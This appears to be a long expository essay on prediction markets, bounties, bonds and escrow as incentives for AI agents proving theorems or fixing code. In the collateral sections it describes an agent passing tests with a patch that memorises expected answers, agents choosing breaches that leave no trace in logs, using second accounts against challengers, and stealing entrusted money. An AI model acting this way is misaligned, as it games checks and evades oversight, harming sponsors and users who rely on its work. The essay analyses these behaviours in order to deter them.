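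Ronnie Horesh's proposal for social policy bonds has met the same objection. *What are Social Policy Bonds?* defines them as tradable bonds that pay a fixed sum only once a stated social goal has been achieved. In *Free riding*, Horesh answers that idle holders hurt themselves. If too many of them sit on their bonds, the goal becomes more remote and the price falls, until somebody willing to do the work can buy them out cheaply. He accepts that some free riders will remain and says this matters only if it makes the bonds less effective than other policies. That standard is reasonable for a goal like world peace, where he thinks nobody knows what would work. A patch can be funded with an ordinary bounty instead, which doesn't pay idle holders.

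Alexander does find one case where claims might beat a bounty. A patient can't tell good doctors from quacks and has a painful disease that goes away by itself in 25% of cases each year. A fee payable on recovery would reward a quack a quarter of the time. If the doctor also had to pay the patient for every failure, a good doctor with an imperfect treatment might decline. Alexander suggests a subsidised market that starts at 25%. A quack who buys at 25 cents expects to gain nothing, while a doctor who can raise the chance to 65% expects to gain 40 cents a claim. This is the earlier rule of selling at *s*₀, which is most useful when the outcome may well happen without anyone's help. However, other traders can still copy a famous doctor's bets.

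### Races for a bounty

An ordinary bounty avoids the problem of idle holders, but it has to be larger to attract rival agents. Suppose two equally good agents each spend $30 on the patch, with independent 90% chances of success, and only the first to succeed is paid. Each agent's chance of collecting is then 49.5%, so the bounty has to be about $61 to attract both, compared with $33.33 for one. The sponsor pays for the work twice, but the chance of getting a working patch rises only from 90% to 99%.

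When Khoriaty (2024) asked Lean users *Is there a bounty system?*, one of them, Kyle Miller, asked why anyone would choose a system that leaves so much uncertainty to the people doing the work. He said that someone who needs illustrations for a book signs a contract with an illustrator rather than announcing a bounty and then choosing whom to pay. Bailey replied that if the sum and the specification are the same, a bounty differs only in that the buyer doesn't have to negotiate with anyone in particular. If the problem was that workers had to race each other, he suggested, the buyer could auction the exclusive right to claim the bounty for a limited period. Another user, Mac Malone, defended the race, arguing that the fear of missing out makes people work faster. He added that an automatically checked bounty protects buyers who can't judge a seller's competence.

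An agent that buys all 100 YES claims gets much the same protection as the winner of Bailey's auction, because it still collects if a rival repairs the patch first. But when two agents hold 50 claims each, they may both wait, since each would prefer that the other do the work. Either would gain $35 by being the only one to work. If one is already working, a second effort raises the chance of a repair from 90% to 99%, which is worth only $4.50 to the other.

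### Paying for the steps in between

In the cases so far, a single agent could do the whole job. Large proofs and programs usually take many steps, and an agent that completes one step has to decide whether to tell the other agents.

Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) analyse this decision in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*. In their simplest example, two equally able agents face two steps, and the second step takes twice as long on average and can't begin before the first is solved. Suppose a reward of $100 goes to whoever completes the second step, and one agent has just solved the first. If it publishes its solution, the two agents are level and it expects $50. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-third chance of finishing the second step before its rival solves the first. Otherwise the rival catches up and they are level again. Keeping quiet is therefore worth 1/3 × $100 + 2/3 × $50, or about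 $67.

Paying for the first step too solves this problem. If that step carries $20 of the $100, publishing and keeping quiet are both worth $60. If it carries more, the agent should publish. Rewards proportional to difficulty would put $33 on the first step, which is more than enough. Banerjee and colleagues prove that when agents differ only in overall ability, proportional rewards make immediate publication an equilibrium for any set of steps whose dependencies don't form a cycle.

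Secrecy can also slow the work a lot. Suppose ten equal agents face a chain of twenty steps, each of which would take one agent a day on average. They finish in about two days if they share every step, and in nearly two weeks if each works alone. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because this model assumes that ten agents solve a step ten times as fast as one. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) also cautions that researchers can stay out of a race altogether, so it is not at all clear that sharing speeds up the final result. In other models it reviews, though, credit for intermediate results does often get them published.

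A tradable claim on the final result rewards a first step a little better than a single prize does, because an agent can buy YES claims, publish the step and sell when the price rises, as the first agent in the patch market could do on Wednesday. But its reward depends on how many claims it could afford and how far the price moved, which may have little to do with how difficult the step was.

### Splitting a claim between two proofs

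Suppose a sponsor wants a proof of statement B. Alice can prove statement A, and Bob can prove that A implies B, but neither can prove B alone. A trading rule called logical share splitting lets them divide the profit without showing each other their proofs. A trader may exchange a claim on A and a claim on B for a claim on A∧B, which pays $1 if both are true, and a claim on A∨B, which pays $1 if at least one is true. The exchange also works in reverse.

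| A | B | Claim on A + claim on B | Claim on A∧B + claim on A∨B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $1 + $1 = $2 | $1 + $1 = $2 |
| true | false | $1 + $0 = $1 | $0 + $1 = $1 |
| false | true | $0 + $1 = $1 | $0 + $1 = $1 |
| false | false | $0 + $0 = $0 | $0 + $0 = $0 |

The total is the same in every row, so the exchange needs no new collateral. The rule works for any two statements, including negations such as ¬A ("A is false").

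The market needs a few more rules. A trader who submits a proof that two statements are equivalent may swap a claim on one for a claim on the other. A trader can redeem a claim on a proved statement for $1. A claim on a plain contradiction is free, since it can never pay out.

Claims on B trade at 60 cents. Alice's proof of A shows that ¬A is equivalent to a contradiction, so she can turn free claims into claims on ¬A. She sells one to Bob for 20 cents. Bob buys a claim on B for 60 cents and exchanges the two for claims on ¬A∧B and ¬A∨B. The claim on ¬A∧B is worthless because A is true. But ¬A∨B means the same as "A implies B", which Bob can prove, so he redeems that claim for $1. He spent 80 cents, so he and Alice each gain 20 cents. Together they earn the 40-cent difference between the price of B and the $1 it is worth.

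Bob doesn't have to know whether Alice has a proof or is only guessing. If A is true, then so is B, and his claim on B pays. If A is false, his claim on ¬A pays. Either way, he is sure of at least $1, and the exchange lets him collect that $1 before anyone settles A or B.

A simpler design has no splitting rule and reverses the prices, so that a claim is worth $1 if its statement is false and nothing if it is true. Anyone with a proof can create claims on the proved statement for free and sell them to people who doubt it. Alice's half of the trade works much the same way in this design.

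Ordinary bounties can also divide the work. Suppose a sponsor offers $99 for a proof of B. Bob privately files a proof that A implies B with the market and offers $90 for a proof of A. When someone proves A, the market pays that person Bob's $90, combines the two proofs and pays Bob the $99. The work of proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, was divided in a similar way. William Thurston showed that it would follow from a broader conjecture of his own, which Grigori Perelman later proved.

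This arrangement is easier to follow than share splitting, but it puts Bob's money at risk. Suppose he reduces a $10 problem to two lemmas, or intermediate results, and offers $3 for one and $4 for the other. If someone proves the first and the second turns out to be false, he has lost $3 and won't collect the $10. His other $4 stays locked up unless the offer has an end date. In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh have begun to test whether AI agents can coordinate their proofs through a market.

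### Keeping the proof secret

Alice has to keep her proof of A secret to profit from it. If she published it, anyone could create claims on ¬A for nothing, and Bob would have no reason to buy one from her. A market built to encourage cooperation on proofs could therefore end up producing prices that everyone trusts while the proofs themselves stay secret.

The laboratory in Hanson's neutrino story did publish, because the news moved the price in its favour. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that a trader with secret knowledge has every incentive to publicise it after buying claims. For example, an agent with $60 and a secret proof of B can buy 100 claims at 60 cents, publish the proof, sell the claims for about $1 each and move on to another problem.

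This works because the agent has no money left to buy more. But Alice can keep selling claims because they cost her nothing to make, and she earns another 20 cents from each buyer until she publishes. The rule that lets a prover without capital take part also removes her reason to disclose the proof.

Hirshleifer's argument has another gap, because a trader profits once others believe the result, whether or not they can follow the reasoning. The sponsor can address this by making the claim pay only if someone files a readable proof by a deadline. An agent that stays silent past the deadline loses its stake, although it may still wait until the last day. The market's operator could also keep submitted proofs confidential for some years before publishing them, much as a patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly.

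"Readable" is hard to enforce with a program, however. In the discussion of Fomin's website, Bailey noted that a prover could submit a proof that passes the checker but is too scrambled to teach anyone anything, or even a cryptographic certificate that a valid proof exists. If a proof is submitted in the open, somebody could also copy it on its way to the checker and claim the bounty first. Another participant proposed that provers first register a short digital fingerprint of the proof, which establishes priority without revealing the contents. A claim pays whoever holds it, so a copier can't steal that payout, but could buy up cheap claims before the news gets out.

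A claim on a statement's truth may also pay very little for a proof. If mathematicians are confident in a conjecture and its claims trade at 98 cents, an agent that can certainly prove it earns 2 cents a claim. It would have to buy 1,500 claims, for $1,470, to cover $30 of work. One remedy is to make the claim pay only if a proof appears by a deadline. If such claims trade at 3 cents, the agent needs only 31 of them, for less than a dollar. This is simpler than another suggested remedy, which is to reward an explanation as if it had been trading since the market opened, when the price was lower. Under that rule, a bare guess that the conjecture is true would have earned just as much as an explanation.

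### Lemmas nobody ordered

Many useful results would never have a market of their own. If A matters only as a step towards B, Bob may be its only possible customer. He and Alice then have to bargain over the price, which depends on how hard it would be for him to prove A himself.

Paying for a lemma that nobody thought to request is even harder. Bailey asked how its discoverer could get a share of the reward if the lemma later proved critical to several theorems with bounties. Fomin hoped that chains of bounties would pass part of the reward back to whoever supplied the earlier steps, but conceded that this fails for a lemma nobody anticipated. Royalties on later use might help, if the market could stop people from collecting them on elementary rules of logic that every proof needs.

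Hanson's subsidised markets avoid part of this difficulty, because the sponsor doesn't have to work out who contributed how much to an answer. Someone who discovers an unexpected lemma can buy claims on the theorems it makes more likely and then publish the lemma. That helps only if those theorems already have markets and the discoverer recognises that the lemma bears on them.

*Futarchy for Math* (2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale. In a project to formalise the prime number theorem in Lean, the vast majority of the work went into proving the results the theorem depends on, and the results those depend on. A team formalising Fermat's Last Theorem first had to choose among several known versions of the proof, because some would be much easier to formalise. A claim on the final theorem doesn't pay directly for any of this planning.

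The essay's proposal uses futarchy, a method of making decisions by prediction market. A sponsor reserves part of its money as a prize for the finished proof. People then propose ways to break the theorem into smaller statements that together imply it, and traders bet on which plan is most likely to produce a proof by the target date. The rest of the money funds markets on the statements in the winning plan, and people can break those statements down further. The people most confident in a plan would probably hold the most claims on its success, and so have the most reason to work on it. The essay does not recommend that anyone try this.

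Even then, somebody has to write down each statement before anyone can bet on it. Nobody could have listed a claim on Gödel's incompleteness theorem before Gödel formulated it, and by then he had already done a good part of the work.

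## What does collateral do, and how much is needed?

The $100 locked behind 100 complete pairs guarantees that the winning side gets its money. This protects an agent from a sponsor who might not pay, but it doesn't protect the sponsor from an agent who cheats. Suppose an agent buys the 100 YES claims at 60 cents each and submits a patch that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without fixing the bug. The tests pass, and the agent collects $100.

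The $60 the agent paid for its claims is a deposit, but the agent loses it only when the checker reports a failure, so it doesn't protect the sponsor against a patch designed to fool the checker. To guard against such patches, the sponsor can also demand a bond, a deposit that stays locked for a while after the tests pass and that the agent forfeits if somebody shows that it cheated.

The collateral is always $1 per complete pair. A bond has to outweigh the gain from cheating, so its size depends on the job and on how likely someone is to notice the cheating.

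### Who loses the money

A human contractor who cheats risks a lawsuit and a damaged reputation, but an AI agent can vanish, run as many copies at once, or return under another name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that new identities are easy to create on a public blockchain, so a client who knows exactly which account cheated may still have nobody to punish. The law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a legal person that can be liable for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, add that legal duties alone wouldn't give an agent a reason to comply.

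Locking money in advance solves part of this problem. The winner of a claim doesn't have to find the loser, and a sponsor can keep the bond of an agent that no longer exists. But if the agent's operator put up the bond, the operator loses the money, and the loss affects the agent only through training, selection or its computing budget, as profits do. An agent whose operator was about to shut it down anyway has little to lose. A bond therefore mainly deters whoever paid for it, and works best if that party also chooses the agent's model, instructions and safeguards.

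Each copy of an agent needs its own bond. A $400 bond may be enough to stop one agent from cheating for $100, but it is not enough to stop an operator who runs fifty copies on fifty jobs behind that same bond and could gain $5,000 by cheating on all of them.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue for combining a bond with escrow in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for agents that hand work to one another. The client's payment stays in escrow until the work is verified, and the worker posts a bond before starting. The contract treats the work as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period by posting a matching bond. If agent A hires B and B passes part of the job to C, A has no contract with C, so A holds B liable and B has to recover the money from C. B's bond should therefore cover C's mistakes as well as its own.

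If someone finds an error after the challenge period, the worker gets a lower reputation score but keeps the money. So a bond deters only cheating that is likely to be discovered while the bond is still locked.

### How large the bond must be

Suppose cheating earns an agent *G* if nobody notices and costs it a bond *S* if somebody does, which happens with probability *d*. On average, cheating earns

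(1 − *d*)*G* − *dS*,

so it doesn't pay if

*S* ≥ *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

This assumes that the payment is still in escrow when somebody catches the agent, so the agent never receives it. If the agent already has the money and can disappear with it, the agent keeps *G* even if caught, so the bond must be at least *G*/*d*. The table gives both amounts for *G* = $100.

| Chance of detection | Bond if payment is still in escrow | Bond if the agent already has the payment |
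|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | $400 | $500 |
| 0.5 | $100 | $200 |
| 0.9 | $11 | $111 |
| 0.99 | $1 | $101 |

The columns always differ by exactly *G*, so holding back a $100 payment reduces the bond needed by $100. Without escrow, the sponsor needs a $100 bond even if the checker is perfect.

A better checker also reduces the capital an agent has to lock up in bonds. An agent with $1,000 can take on two jobs at a time if each needs a $400 bond, and ninety if each needs $11. At 5% interest, locking up $400 for a year costs $20, while locking up $11 costs about 55 cents. If jobs tie up the bond for a year and agents pass that cost on in their fees, a sponsor could spend up to $19 more per job on checking and still save money.

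The formula assumes that an agent earns nothing if it doesn't cheat. If the agent expects a profit *h* from honest work and loses that profit by cheating, the bond can fall to ((1 − *d*)*G* − *h*)/*d*. With an honest profit of $10, the required bond is $350 at *d* = 0.2 and zero at *d* = 0.9.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If honest agents lose their bonds with probability *f* and otherwise just break even, the bond must be at least

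*G*(1 − *d*)/(*d* − *f*).

At *d* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, this comes to $800. Honest agents would lose $80 a job on average and would stay away unless the sponsor raised their pay by the same amount. If the checker punishes honest agents as often as cheats, no bond will help.

### Paying people to look for errors

Detecting errors costs money, and *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes to pay for it out of the bonds. In its protocol, a sponsor publishes a task with its rules and data. Workers offer to do the task and post bonds, and the network selects one of them. That worker publishes its result with supporting evidence, and a challenge period begins. Anyone may post a bond and present evidence of an error, after which a bonded verifier, or a group of them, decides who is right. Others can challenge that decision. If nobody challenges the result in time, the worker gets its bond back.

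One of their examples resembles the patch market. A maintainer of open-source software publishes the desired change and a test suite, and a worker submits its code with a bond. Challengers then rebuild the program and look for hidden behaviour or inputs that break it.

Shi and Joo require a bond *B* that satisfies

*B* > *F*/*P*,

where *F* is the cost of a challenge and *P* the estimated probability that the result contains an error. If an inspection costs $10 and one result in twenty is faulty, the bond must exceed $200. A challenger who collects the bond then makes a profit on average.

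They conclude from this that honest work is the only rational choice, but the condition leaves out what the worker can gain by cheating. If an inspection costs $10 and the chance of error is 50%, a $21 bond is enough to attract challengers. However, a worker with an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $21 expects to make $39.50 by cheating. The sponsor needs a bond that satisfies both this condition and the earlier one.

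Deterring cheating also removes the challengers' income. With a $400 bond and $10 inspections, challengers break even when one result in forty is faulty. If faults become rarer than that, inspecting loses money, so challengers stop and cheating becomes profitable again. Forfeited bonds alone can make cheating rare but not eliminate it. Shi and Joo suggest funding some challengers to inspect results whether or not they expect a profit, which adds to the sponsor's costs.

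An agent with more than one account can also avoid losing its bond. If it expects someone to catch its false result, it can challenge the result from a second account and collect the bond itself. Paying challengers only part of the bond means the agent loses the rest, but if challengers receive half, the bond has to be twice as large to offer them the same reward.

The protocol assumes that someone can find and demonstrate any given error at a finite cost. Shi and Joo expect better language models to make errors cheaper to find and more likely to be found, but they report no tests of this. The same models could also help a worker hide a defect.

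### Measuring the chance of detection

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the company that provides the agent puts up the collateral, and they measured how often the system detects a breach. The provider registers a promise that a program can check, for example that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It also sets the payout for a breach and deposits a reserve in a blockchain contract. Software attached to the agent records each action the agent takes through its tools, such as sending an email. After each record, the software sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the log so far, which makes any later change to the log detectable.

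A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond. The provider has three days to hand over the log. An independent verifier compares it with the fingerprints and runs the program that tests the promise. If the log shows a breach, or the provider fails to produce a matching log, the user gets the payout and the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the user's bond.

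Hua and colleagues tested the detection step on three existing benchmarks. The first contains attacks that hide malicious instructions in what an agent reads, the second has agents serve airline and retail customers under company rules, and the third, which is small, covers office tasks. In the last two, they also tried adding records that the original software didn't keep. For example, they gave customer-service agents a tool for requesting permission, so the log recorded the customer's answer in a fixed format. The table applies the bond formula to their detection rates, with *G* = $100 and the payment in escrow.

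| Test | Detected from existing records | Bond | Detected with added records | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 93% | $7 | not tried | – |
| Customer service | 18% | $459 | 60% | $67 |
| All three benchmarks | 63.6% | $57 | 79.8% | $25 |

Better records thus cut the bond for customer service by about 85%. They also raised false alarms from 6.7% to 7.4% of runs without a breach. Allowing for false alarms, the bond rises from $25 to $28, and an honest provider loses about $2 a job.

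These bonds are probably too small for an agent that cheats on purpose, because it could choose breaches that leave no trace in the log. For example, the system can check that a user approved a command, but not everything the command did. The rates also assume that the user always files a claim. If users notice only half of the breaches, the 63.6% rate falls to 31.8%, and the bond rises from $57 to $214. In the customer-service and office tests, language models supplied the labels treated as correct. People checked a sample of thirty runs from each benchmark and agreed with 27 labels on one and 24 on the other.

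The rules leave other gaps. Each promise pays at most once per session, so an agent that has already broken one can break it again at no extra cost. All sessions also share one reserve, which in one example holds 1 ether (a cryptocurrency unit), enough for ten payouts of 0.1 ether. If a thousand copies of the agent make the same mistake, most users must wait and hope the provider adds money. A dishonest provider can also trigger breaches in its own sessions and collect the reserve before any real user files a claim. Hua and colleagues note that this would be publicly visible and that the provider would lose its reputation.

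Users are also tempted to trick the agent into a breach to collect the payout. The rules allow this, on the grounds that an agent should keep its promises whatever a user tells it. A larger payout deters the provider more, but it also makes tricking the agent more profitable.

The system depends on the provider installing the recording software correctly, the agent being unable to bypass it, and the verifier being honest. Blockchain fees are less than a cent a session, but Hua and colleagues did not evaluate how efficiently the reserves use capital.

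### Blocking a breach in advance

If detection is certain and comes before the agent can gain anything, the formula gives a bond of zero. Ciliberto and colleagues aim for this by checking every action before it happens. The agent works inside a system called the Airlock, which controls all its tools. To use a tool, the agent must submit a formal proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

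The contract comes with a description of each tool, listing the states the world might be in while the tool runs and afterwards. The agent must prove that the contract's constraints hold in all of them. Because the agent sees only part of the current state, its proof must cover every state consistent with what it sees. The proof must also allow for changes that may occur while the agent prepares it and the Airlock checks it.

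In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, must choose hotels with a rating of at least 7, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. Once the agent has committed €900, it can prove that a further booking of up to €1,100 stays within the budget, but no valid proof exists for a booking of €1,101.

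The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating from a language model that both sides chose when they signed, and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent can prove it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

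Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout the contract for any agent, including a malicious one. The proof assumes that the tools behave as described, that the agent can't get around the Airlock, and that the Airlock's own software works. The parties also have to write what they want in a formal language. For the patch, they could easily forbid the agent to change the test files. But if the contract otherwise requires only that the tests pass, a patch with memorised answers satisfies it. A sponsor who worries about such patches still needs a bond or a better definition of success.

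The method replaces locked capital with computing time, because the agent has to find a proof for every action. Escrow is still needed to guarantee the fee.

### Reputation as a bond

An agent that expects more business risks losing it by cheating, even if it has posted no deposit. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that handles other people's money and can steal at any time. The amount entrusted to it grows with its average rating and the length of its record. An honest agent earns a fee on every dollar it handles. A thief takes a share of the money, forfeits its stake, pays to re-enter the market, and starts again with a damaged reputation or a new name.

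In their numerical example, the agent earns a fee of 6 cents per dollar and could steal 70 cents. Suppose reputation changes very slowly, and the agent values money one period from now at 90% of money today. A fee of 6 cents every period is then worth 60 cents in total, less than the 70 cents it could steal at once, so each additional dollar of business makes theft more tempting. With their re-entry cost, the agent does best to stay honest until it handles about 45% of the largest possible volume and to steal above that level, so clients who rely on ratings would trust it most when it has the most reason to steal.

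If the agent is more patient and values a dollar next period at 95 cents today, the same fees are worth $1.20 per dollar of business, and a better reputation makes it more honest. A stake can have the same effect on the impatient agent. Suppose that agent must lock up 30 cents for every dollar it handles, at a cost of 3% a period. Theft now brings in 40 cents, while honest fees, less the cost of the stake, are worth 51 cents.

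If locking up money costs 5% a period, a stake that deters theft without relying on the prospect of future business has to be about 62 cents per dollar handled. This assumes that a thief always loses its stake. If only 63.6% of thefts are caught, the rate in the insurance tests, the stake has to rise to about $1.01 per dollar.

Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the required stake never makes honest agents work harder and may make them work less, because locked money makes each extra client less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. They also find that theft is generally profitable in fewer situations if a thief has to start again under a new name than if it keeps its account and part of its record.

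### The price of locked money

As with the ten-year claim earlier, interest lost on the collateral lowers a claim's price. At 5% a year, even a trader who is certain of YES has no reason to pay more than about 95 cents for a YES claim that settles in a year, so a price of 95 cents may mean that traders are certain.

The same applies to less certain claims. An agent with belief *q* will pay at most *q*/1.05 for a YES claim that settles in a year, and at most (1 − *q*)/1.05 for a NO claim. If *q* = 0.8, it buys YES below 76.2 cents and NO when the YES price is above 81.0 cents. Between those prices, it expects to earn more by leaving its money in the bank. This gap is about 4.8 cents whatever the agent believes, but only about a tenth of a cent for a contract that settles in a week.

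An agent that can earn 30% a year elsewhere will pay at most 77 cents for a claim certain to pay a dollar in a year. Interest on the collateral, which Hanson proposed, narrows this gap between price and payout, and so does cancellation, which lets traders recover their money before the result.

High collateral requirements also exclude knowledgeable agents that have little money. An agent with $45 may understand the patch better than anyone else, but it can't post a $400 bond. With full collateral, it can buy at most 75 YES claims at 60 cents each. The sponsor wants a skilled agent but may end up choosing only among rich ones.

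Another party can put up the money. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, compare this to construction, where an insurer backs a contractor's performance bond. They consider escrow sufficient when the client risks only the fee. If the agent has to handle the client's own money before anyone can check the result, as in trading, an underwriter estimates the risk, charges a premium and promises to reimburse losses. The underwriter may still demand some collateral from the agent's provider, since a provider with nothing at stake has less reason to prevent losses. The underwriter also needs a track record to judge the agent by, which a new or renamed agent can't supply.

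### Borrowing to buy claims

An agent short of capital can also borrow. With $20, it can buy 33 YES claims at 60 cents and gain about $13 if the patch passes. Adding the $40 loan from the earlier example lets it buy 100 claims and gain $40, before interest. The larger purchase also moves the price further, so the price reflects more of what the agent knows.

Nechepurenko proves that claims that may pay nothing can't fully secure a loan that is still outstanding at settlement. Unless the lender has other collateral or a guarantee, it must be repaid before then, so Axient has a program sell some of the borrower's claims before trading closes. If an agent has borrowed $40 against 100 claims and they trade at 75 cents, the program has to sell 54 to repay the loan, and the agent keeps 46. At 45 cents, it has to sell 89. Below 40 cents, even selling all 100 doesn't cover the debt.

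The program has to set the number of claims to sell before the sale prices are known. It plans for the worst case within a list of conditions specified in advance, such as falling prices, missing buyers and slow payment. Nechepurenko proves that the sale repays the debt if conditions stay within the list and the planned sale is large enough to cover the worst case. Once the debt is repaid, the result of the contract can't cause the lender a loss on the loan. If the market closes early or the buyers disappear, nothing can guarantee repayment without outside money. The calculations use constructed examples rather than market data.

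How much an agent can borrow thus depends on what a forced sale would bring. Ignoring interest, an agent can safely buy claims worth at most twice its own money if the sale would recover half the purchase price, and at most five times if it would recover 80%. Nechepurenko offers this rule only as an illustration, because in a real market the price falls as the program sells. Several borrowers may also be counting on the same buyers, and a single bid for 54 claims at 75 cents would cover only one of these loans if ten needed it.

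Early repayment can also remove a worker's reason to do the work. In the earlier example, $30 of work on the patch added $70 to the expected payout of 100 claims. Suppose the loan comes due before the agent has done the work, while claims still trade at 60 cents. The program sells 67 of them, and the work would add only about $23 to the value of the other 33, which is less than the $30 it costs.

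## What happens when claims are cancelled or a contract is voided?

An agent that has to repay a loan before Friday can cash out its YES claims without finding a buyer for them. If YES claims trade at 75 cents, the agent can buy an equal number of NO claims at 25 cents and cancel each pair for $1. This leaves it with 75 cents per YES claim, the same as if it had sold them.

Two agents on opposite sides can also exit together by having their claims cancelled. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015), the white paper of an early blockchain prediction market, gives the example of a trader who wants 0.7 ether for a claim on one outcome and another who wants 0.3 ether for a claim on the opposite outcome. The exchange cancels both claims and pays each trader the asking price, less fees, so neither has to wait for someone new to enter the market.

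Cancellation also frees money from positions that offset each other. An agent with 100 YES claims and 70 NO claims can cancel 70 pairs and take out $70. It gives up nothing, because those pairs would have paid the same $70 on Friday.

When the result is obvious, winners can buy losing claims for almost nothing and cancel the pairs to collect before the checker reports it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, describes a self-settling market that relies on such purchases. That market is vulnerable because every winner needs a loser's claim, so the losers could refuse to sell for less than, say, 40 cents. In the patch market, losers have little time to wait for a better price because their claims become worthless at noon on Friday.

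### Why the two prices add up to $1

If a YES claim costs 55 cents and a NO claim 40 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 95 cents, cancel the pair for $1 and keep 5 cents. If buyers instead offer 65 cents for YES and 40 cents for NO, the trader can split $1 into one claim of each kind, sell both for $1.05 and again keep 5 cents. Neither trade requires an opinion about the patch or ties up money. Traders who look for such gaps push the sum of the two prices back to about $1, give or take fees.

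This holds even when a long wait makes a nearly certain claim cheap. In a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, the NO claim traded at around 96 cents for months (Gebele and Matthes, 2026, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*). Because the two prices sum to $1, the YES claim had to cost about 4 cents, though hardly anyone can have thought the event that likely. A trader who sold YES claims at that price would have locked up 96 cents for each one for most of a year to earn only about 4.2%.

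On Polymarket, YES and NO claims share one order book, so their prices can't become inconsistent. The effect of cancellation is easier to see in linked contracts. Suppose a maintainer will adopt exactly one of three patches, A, B or C, each with its own contract. A NO claim on A and a NO claim on B together pay $1 if the maintainer adopts A or B, and $2 if the maintainer adopts C. That equals $1 in cash plus a YES claim on C. Polymarket lets traders exchange the two NO claims for the cash and the YES claim before settlement, but doesn't offer the reverse.

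Gebele and colleagues searched order books from April and May 2026 for prices that broke these equalities. They found 36 episodes in which a trader could have converted NO claims immediately for a profit. In another 2,098, profiting would have required the reverse conversion, which Polymarket doesn't support, so a trader would have had to wait for settlement. On an earlier version of Polymarket, which had no conversion, the two kinds of gap were about equally common. The two periods differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that traders close a gap faster when they can get their money back at once.

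### A subsidy that anyone can collect

Cancellation causes trouble for a sponsor who wants to know whether a statement A is true and will pay for either a proof or a disproof. Suppose the sponsor offers 10,000 pairs of claims, one on A and one on ¬A, at 99 cents a pair, and expects to spend $100 on attracting mathematicians. The blogger DaemonicSigil points out in *Are mathematicians just not trying hard enough?* that an agent with $99 can buy 100 pairs, cancel them for $100, and start again. After 100 rounds, the agent has collected the whole subsidy without proving or disproving A.

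The operator can't solve this by removing the cancel button if the market allows logical share splitting, the exchange that let Alice and Bob divide the profit from their two proofs. DaemonicSigil's 2026 sequel, *Logical Share Splitting*, gives the derivation:

1. The trader exchanges the claims on A and ¬A for a claim on A∧¬A and a claim on A∨¬A.
2. A∧¬A is a contradiction, so that claim is worth nothing.
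3. A∨¬A is true by the law of excluded middle, the rule that either a statement or its negation holds. The trader redeems that claim for $1 without finding out which of the two is true.

If a contract is sure to settle one way or the other, a trader could collect the cent even without cancellation by holding both claims until one paid. A sponsor who wants to reward only proofs therefore has to sell claims that can both turn out worthless.

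A sponsor who wants a proof of A but not a disproof can sell claims on A alone, below the market price. As in the patch market, idle traders will take some of the subsidy.

### Claims that a proof exists

DaemonicSigil's first remedy is to sell claims on "A has a proof" and "¬A has a proof". These statements are not opposites, because there may be no proof of either A or ¬A. A trader who holds both claims therefore can't cancel them and gets paid only if somebody establishes one of the two.

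One difficulty is that somebody might show that a proof exists without producing it, and the sponsor would have to decide whether that is good enough. Another is that the checker would need a formal description of a proof system inside the language it checks, which DaemonicSigil later wrote looked complicated to build and use.

A deadline has much the same effect with ordinary binary claims. The sponsor can sell YES claims on "someone will prove A by 31 December" and on "someone will disprove A by 31 December". Suppose it gets 50 cents for the first and 10 cents for the second. If someone proves or disproves A by then, the sponsor pays out $1 and loses 40 cents overall. If no one does, it keeps the 60 cents. At most one of the claims can pay, unless the axioms are inconsistent, so $1 of collateral is enough for both. The sponsor gets that collateral back if the deadline passes without a result.

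### A logic in which the pair doesn't cancel

The second remedy switches to intuitionistic logic, which does not have the law of excluded middle. In this logic, a proof of "A or B" must include a proof of A or a proof of B. A trader can still exchange claims on A and ¬A for a claim on A∨¬A, but can redeem it only after somebody has proved A or ¬A.

A trader can still split $1 into a claim on A and a claim on ¬A, so the two prices can't add up to more than $1 for long, but they can add up to less. If traders knew that A could be neither proved nor disproved, both claims would be worth nothing.

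Lean's core logic is already intuitionistic and the law of excluded middle is an extra assumption, so the checker would only have to reject proofs that use it. But the sponsor would also be rejecting many arguments that mathematicians normally accept. For example, someone who derives a contradiction from ¬A has proved only ¬¬A, which can be weaker than A in intuitionistic logic.

Alice and Bob's earlier trade also relied on the law of excluded middle, so they need a different trade. As before, Alice can prove A and Bob can prove that A implies B. Claims on B now trade at 80 cents. Bob uses an irreversible conversion, which replaces a claim with one on a stronger statement. The new claim may be worth less than the old one, but never more.

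| Bob's step | What he holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Buys a claim for 80¢ | B |
| Converts it irreversibly | B∧(A∨¬A) |
| Rewrites it in an equivalent form | (B∧A)∨(B∧¬A) |
| Adds a free claim on a contradiction | (B∧A)∨(B∧¬A), and (B∧A)∧(B∧¬A) |
| Applies share splitting in reverse | B∧A, and B∧¬A |
| Uses his proof that A implies B | A, and B∧¬A |
| Sells the claim on A to Alice for 90¢ | B∧¬A |

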